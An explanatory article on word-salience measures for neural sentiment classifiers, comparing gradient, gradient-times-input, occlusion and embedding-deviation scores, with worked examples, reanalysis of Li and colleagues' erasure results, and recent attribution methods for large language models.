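# Comparing gradients, occlusion and distance from the average word vector as salience measures in neural sentiment models

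## What a salience score claims about a sentiment model

Sentiment classification sorts texts by the opinion they express, for instance film reviews into positive and negative. Neural networks do this well, but a trained network outputs only a classification, which it computes using thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. A salience score is a partial remedy. It is a number for one input word, meant to measure how much that word matters to the network's output. Researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap, with stronger colour on higher-scoring words.

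Three simple salience measures for sentiment models go back to a group around Jiwei Li at Stanford. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) took the gradient from computer vision, where researchers had used it to trace a network's decision about an image to single pixels. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes, and in text the input unit is a word's vector instead of a pixel. The paper also measured how far a word's vector lies from the average vector of its sentence, a method the group called surprisingly easy. A year later, in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) deleted words and recorded how the output changed. They objected that the gradient treats the decision score as a linear combination of input features, an assumption they called "overly strong".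 Deleting a word and running the network again doesn't require this assumption.

The three measures can rank the words of the same sentence differently. Whether those rankings contradict each other depends on what each score measures, and therefore on how the network turns words into a sentiment prediction.

### From words to class scores

One example in the 2015 paper is the sentence "I hate the movie". The network first looks up each word's embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the word at the input. In Li's models an embedding has 60 numbers, so this four-word sentence enters as 240. "Hate" has the same embedding here as in "I hate to leave", because only the layers above take context into account.

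A recurrent network goes through the sentence from left to right and keeps a running summary, the hidden vector. At word $t$ it combines the embedding $e_t$ with the previous hidden vector $h_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + V e_t)$$

Here $W$ and $V$ are matrices the network learns in training, and $f$ is a function that squashes each value into a fixed range (tanh in the 2015 models). After "movie", $h_4$ represents the whole sentence. By then the embedding of "hate" has passed through three updates, its own and those for the two words after it.

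A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a memory cell with gates to a recurrent network. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the new word enters the cell, how much of the old content stays and how much the cell passes on. A bidirectional LSTM runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, then joins their final vectors.

Transformers use self-attention instead of reading the sentence step by step. Each position computes a weighted mix of vectors from all positions, and the weights depend on how well its "query" vector matches the "key" vector at each position. Each layer computes several such mixes in parallel. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes all these architectures as ways of turning word vectors into higher-level representations. The same salience measures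 apply to all these networks because each has embeddings at the bottom and an output at the top.

At the top, a linear layer turns the sentence representation into one class score $S_c$ for each class $c$. A function called softmax then converts the class scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The conversion from class scores to probabilities matters for salience because probabilities near 0 or 1 change little when the scores change. Suppose there are two classes with equal scores. Adding one point to the score for "negative" raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.73. If "negative" already leads by eight points, adding one more raises its probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9999. The probability is then saturated, meaning it is so close to its limit that small input changes hardly affect it. A word that strongly affects the class score can therefore seem unimportant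 when salience is measured on the probability.

Papers differ in which model output they use to calculate salience. Sun and colleagues define gradient scores using the class score before softmax. Li and colleagues in 2015 also used a class score in their definition, but described their heatmaps as derivatives of the loss, or training error. These derivatives shrink towards zero when the network is confident and correct. The 2016 erasure work used the log-likelihood of the correct label, which is the logarithm of its probability.

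### Three meanings of "important"

The importance of "hate" in this sentence can mean any of three things, and each score measures a different one. The gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the output would move if the vector for "hate" shifted slightly. Occlusion, which covers deleting, zeroing, masking or replacing a word and comparing outputs, measures the effect of presence, or how different the output would be if the word were absent. The deviation score, the squared distance between a word's embedding and the sentence average, measures distinctiveness, or how much the vector for "hate" stands out among the vectors of its sentence.

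*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and presence with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The capital is far more sensitive to the second investment, since an extra dollar there returns almost ten times as much. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final sum and the second for $10,000. Both rankings are correct, but ranking by sensitivity is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, and ranking by presence for explaining where the money came from.

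When a sentiment model's output is near saturation, it may hardly react to a small shift in the vector for "hate" and still change a great deal when the word is removed. The gradient describes only the space immediately around a word's vector, and a small shift within that space doesn't produce another word, because word vectors are separate points. Occlusion requires choosing a baseline to stand in for the absent word, such as a vector of zeros, a mask token or the average embedding. Ancona and colleagues think that an explanation should usually report the effect of a word's presence, and that sensitivity suits other work, such as finding the smallest change to an input that changes a prediction. Reporting the effect of presence is a reasonable default for someone who wants to know why a review was classified as negative.

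Distinctiveness differs from the other two measures because its computation doesn't involve the model's output. Anyone with the four embeddings of "I hate the movie" can compute the deviation scores without running the network, and replacing every layer above the embeddings would leave the scores unchanged. Any connection between the scores and the prediction must therefore come from training. Li and colleagues supposed that a network that learns its embeddings from scratch will push words that signal sentiment away from the others, so that they stand out even after many layers of computation. They proposed the measure only for networks of this kind. A high deviation score is evidence about the prediction only to the extent that this hypothesis about training holds.

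### Signs, dimensions and the choice of class

Only some salience scores can be negative. A positive occlusion score means that the word supports a class, and a negative one means that removing the word raises the score for that class. In 2016 Li and colleagues found a strongly negative score for "revelatory" in a negative review that called a film flat "but with a revelatory performance", meaning that the model did better on the review without the word. The size of a gradient (the gradient norm) and a squared distance are never negative.

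An unsigned salience score doesn't show whether a word pushes the model towards a class or away from it, and readers of heatmaps tend to assume a direction unconsciously. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, scored words by their squared derivatives for the class "very negative". In a sentence complaining that a film is neither as romantic nor as thrilling as it should be, "thrilling" received a comparatively high score, which is compatible with either direction. Ancona and colleagues left the absolute gradient out of their comparison because it has no sign. Gradient times input, the dot product of the derivative with the word's embedding, is a related measure that does have a sign.

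The derivative with respect to a word's 60-number embedding is itself 60 numbers. The 2015 heatmaps showed all of them, with one row for each word and one cell for each dimension, so readers had to judge which row looked brightest. Ranking words requires a single number per word, and the method of combining the derivatives can change the ranking. Suppose embeddings had two dimensions and the derivatives were (3, 0) for one word and (2, 2) for another. Adding absolute values gives 3 and 4, which ranks the second word higher. Taking the Euclidean length gives 3 and about 2.8, which ranks the first word higher. Arras and colleagues add up the squares, which gives the same ranking as the length.

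Transformers often need one more step, because many split rare words into pieces. In a heatmap that Sun and colleagues reproduce, the surname of the actor Van Damme appears as two fragments, each with its own colour. Some meanings also belong to a phrase rather than a single word. In "the movie is fascinating", the natural unit to highlight is "fascinating", but Sun and colleagues observe that adding "not" before it makes the unit "not fascinating". A method that gives each word one number has to divide the phrase's contribution between "not" and "fascinating".

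A word's salience score is always relative to a class. Li and colleagues used the correct class both times, as did Arras and colleagues, and Ancona and colleagues describe this as the usual choice. The choice matters only when the network misclassifies the text. Arras and colleagues give the example of a very negative review containing the words "must-see list", which their network classified as very positive. Scores for the predicted class explain what the network did by showing which words pushed it towards "very positive", and "must-see" is a likely candidate. Scores for the true class suit error analysis, and there the same word should count against "very negative".

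An unsigned score may be the same for both classes. Two class probabilities sum to 1, so the derivative of one is the negative of the derivative of the other, and the two gradients have the same norm. Class scores don't have this symmetry, because the network computes each with its own weights.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap of "I hate the movie" with all its colour on "hate" looks right to people because they know what "hate" means, whether or not the model relied on that word. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg insisted on separating an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. As quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), they define plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A salience score is faithful to the extent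 that it reflects what the model uses.

A salience score can be faithful to the model but look wrong to readers, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a classifier had learned from its training reviews that "movie" goes with complaints and "film" with praise. A score that ranked "movie" highest would look broken to most readers, even though it was faithful. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who judge explanations by eye prefer those that match their expectations, and so may penalise a method that follows the network more closely. They add that when a heatmap looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the explanation or the network is at fault.

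The early evidence for the three measures mostly concerned their plausibility. In 2015 Li and colleagues cited the deviation score's emphasis on relevant sentiment words as a point in its favour. But a sentiment dictionary would also emphasise those words, without any access to the network.

Testing faithfulness is harder because nobody can directly observe a network's reasoning and compare it with the scores. Researchers use proxies such as the deletion test, which removes words in order of their scores and measures how fast the prediction changes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and it calls validation an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as something a method either has or lacks, because a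 counterexample is easy to find for almost any method. They asked for graded criteria for how faithful a method is and how likely it is to be faithful in practice.

### The data and the models

Much of the evidence comes from one small network and one dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Each sentence has a parse tree that divides it into phrases and words. Every node of the tree has its own sentiment label, giving 215,154 labelled phrases in all. The labels fall into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and a coarser version of the task uses only positive and negative.

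Li and colleagues trained on every node of every tree as a separate sequence of words, so their networks learned from single words and short phrases as well as whole sentences. This presumably helps the embedding of a word such as "hate" to encode that word's own sentiment. They trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, each with 60-dimensional embeddings and hidden vectors. They trained with AdaGrad, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, and with dropout, which switches off random units during training, at a rate of 0.1. In their 2016 erasure study, Li and colleagues reported higher five-class accuracies for the same three types of network.

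| Network | Two classes, 2015 | Five classes, 2015 | Five classes, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.850 | 0.429 | 0.453 |
| LSTM | 0.870 | 0.469 | 0.501 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.878 | 0.488 | 0.526 |

The 2015 gradient heatmaps and the 2016 erasure scores thus describe networks of different accuracy, so differences between their results may not come from the salience measures.

Li's group also released a trained bidirectional LSTM. Arras and colleagues used it in 2017 on the treebank's 2,210 test sentences, and *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) used it again. Arras and colleagues measured an accuracy of 46.3% on five classes and 82.9% on two, with neutral sentences left out. Both figures are below those of the 2015 paper (48.8% and 87.8%), perhaps because of a different training run or a different way of evaluating. Because the later studies share this network,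 agreement among them is weaker evidence of how sentiment models behave than agreement across separately trained networks would be.

The other commonly used dataset is IMDB, officially Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*. It has 25,000 strongly positive or negative reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing. Ancona and colleagues trained two networks on it, an LSTM and a very shallow network without recurrence.

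## Gradient measures and what they show about a word

Li and colleagues derived their gradient score from a linear approximation. The class score $S_c$ is a complicated nonlinear function of the embeddings, but over a short enough distance any smooth function is almost a straight line. If one embedding moves from $e$ to a nearby vector $e'$ while the other words stay fixed, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

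$$S_c(e') \approx S_c(e) + w(e)^\top (e' - e), \qquad w(e) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}$$

The terms without $e'$ are constant. Collecting them in $b = S_c(e) - w(e)^\top e$ leaves

$$S_c(e') \approx w(e)^\top e' + b$$

Li and colleagues use one symbol for both vectors and write $S_c(e) \approx w(e)^\top e + b$. This has the form of a linear classifier with weights $w(e)$, except that these weights hold only near this word's vector in this sentence, not for every text.

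First-derivative salience is the absolute value of these weights, $|w(e)|$, with one value for each dimension of the embedding. It takes little compute, because a single backward pass through the network (backpropagation, as used in training) gives the derivatives for every word at once.

Suppose an embedding had two dimensions, with $e = (0.5, -1)$ and $w(e) = (2, 1)$. Raising the first number in $e$ by 0.1 would raise the class score by about 0.2. First-derivative salience uses only the weights, not the embedding itself, so the salience scores are 2 and 1.

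### One number per word

The usual ways to combine a word's derivatives are the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm), their Euclidean length (the L2 norm) and the square of that length. In the example they come to 3, about 2.24 and 5.

If the embedding moves a small distance $\varepsilon$ in any direction, the class score can change by at most about $\varepsilon$ times the L2 norm of the gradient. The L1 norm gives the corresponding limit when each number in the embedding can move by up to $\varepsilon$ separately, so it depends on the axes. If all the embeddings were rotated, and the matrix applied to them were rotated to match, the predictions and L2 norms would stay the same but the L1 norms would change. This is a reason to prefer L2, since the axes of a learned embedding have no agreed meaning.

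Squaring the L2 norm exaggerates the contrast between words, so a word with three times another's norm gets nine times its score. But squaring also makes the scores additive. As Arras and colleagues point out, the words' scores add up to the squared gradient norm of the whole sentence, so each score is that word's share of the total.

Li and colleagues did not aggregate over dimensions in their sentiment heatmaps, but they averaged over them in another experiment. This average ranks words in the same order as the L1 norm. They trained a network to compress a sentence into a vector and then reproduce it word by word. Because the task is copying, the relevant input word is known in advance. When the network reproduced "hate", the gradients were largest around "hate" in the input. The match weakened later in the sentence. When the network reproduced "boring", the gradients were larger for the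 words it had just produced, "plot" and "is", than for "boring" in the input.

### Gradient times input

Gradient times input puts the embedding back:

$$w(e)^\top e = \sum_d \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e_d}\, e_d$$

The dot product of the gradient and the word's vector is the term that the linear approximation assigns to the word. As far as the approximation holds, it is positive if the word counts towards the class and negative if it counts against it. In the two-dimensional example it equals $2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times (-1) = 0$, although the gradient norm is 2.24. The class score is sensitive to this word's vector, but the contributions of the two dimensions cancel out.

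*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) traces the use of this product on text to Denil and colleagues (2014). Ding and Koehn compared the product with the vector norm on language models, which predict the next word. Each test checked whether the highest-scoring noun matched the number of the verb or the gender of the pronoun that the model chose. They argue that the norm suits such tests badly because it can't be negative, and a noun that makes the other form more likely should get a negative score.

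The results give this argument only mixed support. With plain gradients, the norm passed more often than gradient times input in 8 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, including all four for the LSTM. Gradient times input did better in three of the four for the transformer. It did better in all 12 only with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added. A sign is useful in principle, but noise in the gradient can flip it.

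### What different papers call the gradient

Papers that report "gradient" scores often measure different things. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared the attention weights of text classifiers with gradients, but they didn't differentiate by the embedding. They used the word's one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the word's own entry and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix $E$ turns this list into the embedding, so by the chain rule the derivative of the output $y$ with respect to the entry for word $w$ at position $t$ is

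$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{tw}} = E_w^\top \frac{\partial y}{\partial e_t}$$

where $E_w$ is the row of the matrix for that word. For the word actually in the sentence, $E_w$ is the embedding $e_t$, and the right-hand side is gradient times input. Jain and Wallace took its absolute value, which discards the sign again. The word in the example would score 0 by their measure and 2.24 by the gradient norm.

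They also held the attention weights fixed while differentiating, so their scores leave out any influence a word has by shifting the network's attention to other words.

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) used the raw derivative, including its sign, to find words for and against a prediction. One classifier was a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which give each word a value that grows with its count in the text and shrinks with the number of texts that contain it. The other was a feedforward network, presumably with the same input. With such features, a word has one derivative rather than one for each of 60 embedding dimensions, so there is nothing to combine. TF-IDF values are never negative, so a positive derivative means that the word counts towards the class. The sign of the derivative for a single embedding dimension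 can't be read this way, because the embedding's value in that dimension may be negative.

| Work | Output | Differentiated by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Class score (definition), loss (heatmaps) | Each embedding dimension | One absolute value per dimension |
| Arras and colleagues | Class score | Each embedding dimension | Sum of squares per word |
| Jain and Wallace | Predicted probability | The word's one-hot entry | Absolute gradient times input |
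| Nguyen | Network output | The word's input feature | Raw derivative, with sign |

A finding that "gradients" agree or disagree with another measure therefore applies to only one row of this table, and extending it to another row requires an argument.

### Class score or loss

Whether it matters that the heatmaps of Li and colleagues show derivatives of the loss instead of the class score depends on the output layer. Take first a binary model with a single logit $s$, which it converts into the probability $p$ of the correct class. The usual loss is $-\log p$, and the chain rule gives

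$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right| = (1 - p)\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial e}\right|$$

The factor $1 - p$ is the same for every word in the sentence, so it changes the overall brightness but not the ranking of the words. At a probability of 0.98, it shrinks every score to a fiftieth of its size, and colours from different sentences are no longer comparable.

With five classes the loss depends on all five class scores:

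$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e} = \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial e} - \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}$$

The gradient of the loss can rank words differently from the gradient of a class score. Suppose a network with one-dimensional embeddings reads "I really hate the movie" and gives "very negative" a probability of 0.6 and "negative" 0.4. "Hate" raises both class scores equally, with derivatives of 3 and 3. "Really" raises "very negative" and lowers "negative", with derivatives of 1 and -1. On the class score for "very negative", "hate" scores 3 and "really" scores 1. On the loss for that class, "hate" scores 0 and "really" scores 0.8. Both rankings make sense, since "hate" makes the review negative and "really" separates the two negative classes.

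A binary model with two class scores behaves like the five-class model here, because its loss depends on the difference between the two scores. The heatmaps probably came from a five-class network, since Li and colleagues report that it classified one of the sentences as "very negative". The words may therefore rank differently in the heatmaps than under the paper's formula.

### Three sentences with "hate"

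Li and colleagues made heatmaps for three sentences and three networks.

| Sentence | Recurrent network | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| I hate the movie | "Hate" high, other words weaker | Clearer focus on "hate" | Almost nothing outside "hate" |
| I hate the movie that I saw last night | "Hate" stands out, but unrelated words also score high | "Hate" stands out | "Hate" stands out |
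| I hate the movie though the plot is interesting | Second clause only | First clause | "Hate the movie" and "plot is interesting" |

They attributed the sharper focus of the two LSTMs to their gates, which they supposed filter out less relevant words, and credited the LSTM's success to this focus. All three networks classified the second sentence correctly.

The recurrent network's heatmap for the third sentence shows no salience for "I hate the movie", even though the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues ran "though the plot is interesting" by itself, the network labelled it positive with high confidence. They concluded that the network relied on the first clause despite its low scores, and that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear cases.

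This check deletes a whole clause. Removing the first clause changed the prediction from very negative to positive. Removing the second leaves "I hate the movie", the first sentence in the table, and the sentiment stayed negative. Judged by how much its presence affects the prediction, the first clause matters more. This is consistent with a separate plot of sentence representations, where "I hate X but ..." lay close to "I hate X", so adding a concession had little effect.

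One possible explanation for the missing salience is a vanishing gradient. The derivative for an early word is a product with one factor for each later update, and if most factors are small, the product approaches zero. Distance alone can't be the reason, because "hate" has about as many words after it in the second sentence, where the same network gave it a high score. Li and colleagues rejected a vanishing gradient, arguing that the network must have used the first clause to classify the sentence correctly. But the gradient could still vanish, because a recurrent network can retain "hate" by driving some hidden values close to the limits of the tanh function. This saturation preserves the information through the later words, but also means that a small shift in the vector for "hate" has almost no effect.

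A word's gradient can be far smaller than its effect on the score, as a toy model shows. Let the score for "very negative" be $4\tanh(2h) - i$, where $h = 2$ is the strength of "hate" and $i = 1$ the strength of "interesting". The score is about 3. Its derivative is about 0.01 for "hate" and -1 for "interesting", so ranking by gradient size puts "interesting" far above "hate". But setting "hate" to zero lowers the score by 4, while setting "interesting" to zero raises it by only 1. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0.02 and -1, which leaves the ranking the same.

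### Is the heatmap wrong?

Backpropagation computes the derivative exactly, up to rounding. If the recurrent network has larger gradients for words in the second clause than for "hate", small shifts in those words' vectors change its output more than small shifts in the vector for "hate". The heatmap is therefore correct as a measure of sensitivity, and the effect of deleting a word cannot refute it.

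Because the scores have no sign, the large values on "plot is interesting", shown in bright colours, could also mark strong evidence against the network's prediction of "very negative".

Li and colleagues offered the score as a measure of how much each part of a word contributes to the decision, but the third sentence is a counterexample. This misinterpretation of the derivative also weakens their comparison of architectures. If a heatmap can fail to highlight the clause that decides the recurrent network's prediction, a sharper heatmap for the LSTM is poor evidence that the LSTM focuses better. The LSTM was more accurate, but three sentences with the same cue word can't establish why.

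### Squared gradients on the treebank

Arras and colleagues looked at many more sentences. In their heatmaps for "very negative", the words of praise "thrilling" and "master" both scored high, the latter in a sentence that calls a film "the master of disaster". For the class "very positive", "difficult" scored high in "a worthy entry into a very difficult genre".

They also ranked all the words in the test sentences by their squared gradients for "very positive". The top ten were "broken-down", "wall", "execution", "lackadaisical", "milestone", "unreality", "soldier", "mournfully", "insight" and "disorienting". Words such as "into", "what", "that", "a" and "of" ranked at the bottom. The scores separate words with a strong meaning from grammatical filler, but several of the highest-scoring words for "very positive" are negative. A low score means that small changes to the word's vector hardly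 affect the output, not that the word counts against the class.

The comparison method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives each word a positive or negative score. It starts with the class score and divides it among the units of each lower layer until it reaches the words. The highest-scoring words for "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", and the lowest-scoring included "wrong", "forgettable" and "shame". The score for a negation also depended on what followed it. With "very negative" as the class, "n't" counted towards the class before "funny" and against it before "waste".

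Part of the contrast that Arras and colleagues see as a weakness of gradients comes from the squaring, which removes the sign. Gradient times input would have been a closer comparison. Another problem is that the word list compares derivatives across sentences. If the class score is unusually steep in one sentence, all its words rank higher, which may help to explain why "wall" and "soldier" appear on the list.

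### Gradients in current language models

Researchers still use the same few formulas on large language models. Such a model can classify a review by generating the word "Negative", and the logit for that word then replaces the class score. As in 2015, there is no standard choice of output. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their salience scores, uses gradient times input on the log-probability of each answer option, partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) instead differentiates the log-odds between the answers "high" and "low", and combines the gradient with the internal vector of each token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. A positive score means that the token pushes the model towards "high". Log-odds suit a two-way choice, such as positive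 or negative, because they depend only on the balance between the two answers.

Grad-ELLM, a method by Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, adds attention to the gradient. In each layer, token $i$ receives

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector that the token passes on through attention, $\lambda_i$ is a weight based on how well the token matches the current query, and $w_c$ is the derivative of the target logit with respect to dimension $c$ of the attention output. This is gradient times input again, applied at the attention layer instead of the embeddings. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a heatmap for "Negative" leaves out the words that count against that label. Huang and Chan report strong results when they removed high-scoring words from the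 input of Llama and Mistral models, but no method was consistently best when they kept those words and removed others.

The plain gradient norm has also returned. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, score each token by

$$\lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the token's embedding, $y$ is the model's final hidden vector and $v$ is a direction that determines which aspect of the output the score explains. If $v$ is the output vector for a chosen word, the result is the L2 norm of the gradient of that word's logit, which is first-derivative salience in a single number. Liu and colleagues call this Semantic Scope. Their Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change alters the whole distribution over next words most. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, whose length controls how sharply peaked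 the distribution is.

They tested all three on six open models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, which had to predict the last word of a passage and translate from German into English. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. Semantic Scope and gradient times input each had the better average in 6 of the 12 combinations of model and task, so neither was generally better. Fisher Scope or Temperature Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12, although the margins were often small. For the smallest Llama model on the passage task, the combined scores were -1.32 for Fisher Scope, -1.30 for Semantic Scope, -1.28 for gradient times input and -0.26 for random deletion.

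Methods that ignore the correct word predict its probability surprisingly well. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that change the whole distribution most are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most. In sentiment classification, the distribution covers only two or five classes, so the advantage may not carry over. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores rely on a linear approximation of the network around the input, as first-derivative salience did in 2015.

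## Occlusion measures, which remove a word and rerun the model

Occlusion finds a word's effect by experiment. It takes the model's output for the whole sentence, removes one word, runs the model again and subtracts:

$$R_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{-i})$$

Here $x$ is the sentence, $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without word $i$, and $f_c$ is the output for class $c$. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* defines the measure for both class scores and probabilities. Unlike the gradient score, the measure uses no linear approximation.

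Occlusion takes more computing time than the gradient, because a sentence of $n$ words requires $n+1$ runs of the model instead of one forward and one backward pass. Each run of a recurrent network also takes longer for a longer sentence, so the total work grows with the square of the length. But occlusion needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial models that return predictions but no gradients.

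### The erasure formula

Li and colleagues scored a word in 2016 by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. The printed formula is

$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e,c) - S(e,c,\neg w)}{S(e,c)}, \qquad S(e,c) = -\log P(c \mid e)$$

where $E$ is the set of test texts that contain the word $w$, $c$ is the correct label of text $e$, and $\neg w$ means that the word is absent.

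This formula gives helpful words a negative score. Removing a helpful word lowers the probability of the correct label, which raises $S$ and makes the numerator negative. Yet the paper's tables list "masterpiece" at 104 and "revelatory", which misled the network, at -0.90. Dropping the minus sign from the definition of $S$ doesn't help, because it cancels in the fraction. The tables imply that the subtraction runs the other way:

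$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \left( \frac{S(e,c,\neg w)}{S(e,c)} - 1 \right)$$

The range of the published scores supports this reading. The printed formula can never exceed 1, so it can't produce the score of 104. The reversed formula has no upper limit, and it can't fall below -1 because $S$ is never negative. This is consistent with the lowest score in the tables, -0.93.

| Network | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
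|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | masterpiece (104) | sweetest (47) | dreadful (44) | stillborn (21) | pathetic (17) |
| LSTM | masterpiece (32) | dreadful (32) | sweetest (14) | pathetic (9.8) | flawless (7.8) |
| Recurrent network | pathetic (8.3) | dreadful (6.2) | brilliant (5.6) | ungainly (4.6) | smartest (4.4) |

Words of praise and condemnation appear together because each score refers to the correct label of its text. In the plain recurrent network, "masterpiece" ranks tenth, with a score of 3.3.

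### Why "masterpiece" scores 104

The divisor $S(e,c)$ is close to zero when the network is confident and correct, so dividing by it inflates the score. If removing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.999 to 0.900, the word scores 104. If removing it lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.1, it scores 3.5. All the words in a sentence share the same divisor, so the division doesn't change their ranking within the sentence, but it makes comparisons between sentences or between networks unreliable.

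Log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, give a fairer comparison, since they don't flatten out near 0 and 1. Suppose that removing "masterpiece" always lowers the log-odds of the correct label by 4.65. Its score then depends only on how confident the network was to begin with:

| Probability with the word | Probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.004 | 3.3 |
| 0.60 | 0.014 | 7.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.079 | 23 |
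| 0.99 | 0.486 | 71 |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 103 |

The same fall in log-odds can therefore produce both the recurrent network's score of 3.3 and a score very near the bidirectional LSTM's 104. Differences in confidence could explain the whole gap, though the published scores aren't enough to establish this. The word must still matter to the bidirectional LSTM, because an average of 104 requires at least one sentence to score 104 or more, and a smaller fall in log-odds could not produce that score.

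Averaging can also distort a word's score, because a single outlier can raise the mean. A word that scores 4 in nine sentences and 1,004 in a tenth has an average of 104, the same as a word that scores 104 in every sentence. Rare words are more exposed to this problem because they have fewer other sentences to offset an outlier.

Li and colleagues took the higher scores as a sign that the bidirectional LSTM is more sensitive to sentiment words than the LSTM, and the LSTM more than the recurrent network. They attributed this to the gates, as they had in 2015. But even on their own scale the order doesn't hold for every word, since "hated" scores 4.3 in the recurrent network and 3.5 in the LSTM. Their heatmaps of single sentences are better evidence, because the shared divisor doesn't distort them. The heatmaps show the two LSTMs concentrating more clearly on sentiment words and giving weight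 to an exclamation mark that the recurrent network ignores. A sharper focus is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from those few sentences, not from the size of the scores.

### Words that mislead the network

A score of -0.90 means that removing the word cut $S$ to a tenth of its value. For "revelatory", the probability of "negative" could have risen from 0.10 to 0.79. A tenfold increase in $S$ gives a score of 9, while a tenfold decrease gives only -0.9, so negative scores look small next to positive ones even when the effects are comparable.

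Li and colleagues found four patterns among the most negative scores of the bidirectional LSTM.

| Pattern | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The word describes the film's content, not its quality | "Shame" in a positive review of a film that "evokes shame" | -0.84 |
| The context reverses the word's usual sentiment | "Bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" | -0.82 |
| The word is hypothetical or ironic | "Enjoying" in "i should be enjoying this" | -0.81 |
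| The word belongs to a concession | "Pleasing" in "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" | -0.72 |

"Revelatory" belongs to the last group too. Patterns like these are useful for error analysis, and an unsigned gradient can't reveal them.

Some entries fit none of the four. "Captivating" scores -0.76 in "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners", a review labelled "positive". The word is positive too, but it probably led the network to predict "very positive", which counts as a mistake when there are five classes.

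Another odd case is a test text containing only "brimful" and a full stop. Its label is neutral, and the word scores -0.86 in the recurrent network. Removing the word leaves only the full stop, so the score mostly reflects how the network treats a nearly empty input.

### Ways to make a word absent

Deleting a word shifts every later word one position earlier, so "I hate the movie" becomes "I the movie". The result may be ungrammatical, or grammatical with a different meaning, as when "not bad" becomes "bad".

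Replacing a word with a zero vector keeps the other words in their places, but the zero vector isn't the embedding of any real word. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* uses zero vectors instead of deletion, citing deletion's worse results on a test of grammatical agreement. Papers differ in what they mean by "zero", however. In the experiments in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), zero erasure inserts the padding token, whose embedding need not be a zero vector. This token is number 0 in the vocabulary and normally fills short texts up to a common length.

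A mask token is a placeholder for a hidden word. It suits BERT, a transformer encoder trained to predict hidden words, but Kim and colleagues object that the token never appears in the training data of a sentiment classifier built on BERT. Decoders, the transformers that generate text one token at a time, usually have no mask token. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, points out that a mask written into the text is an unfamiliar symbol for a decoder, whereas deletion at least leaves ordinary words next to each other.

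Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared how much five methods of removing tokens reduced accuracy. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random from the inputs of BERT and its relative RoBERTa, with ten training runs for each. The tasks were SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford treebank, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

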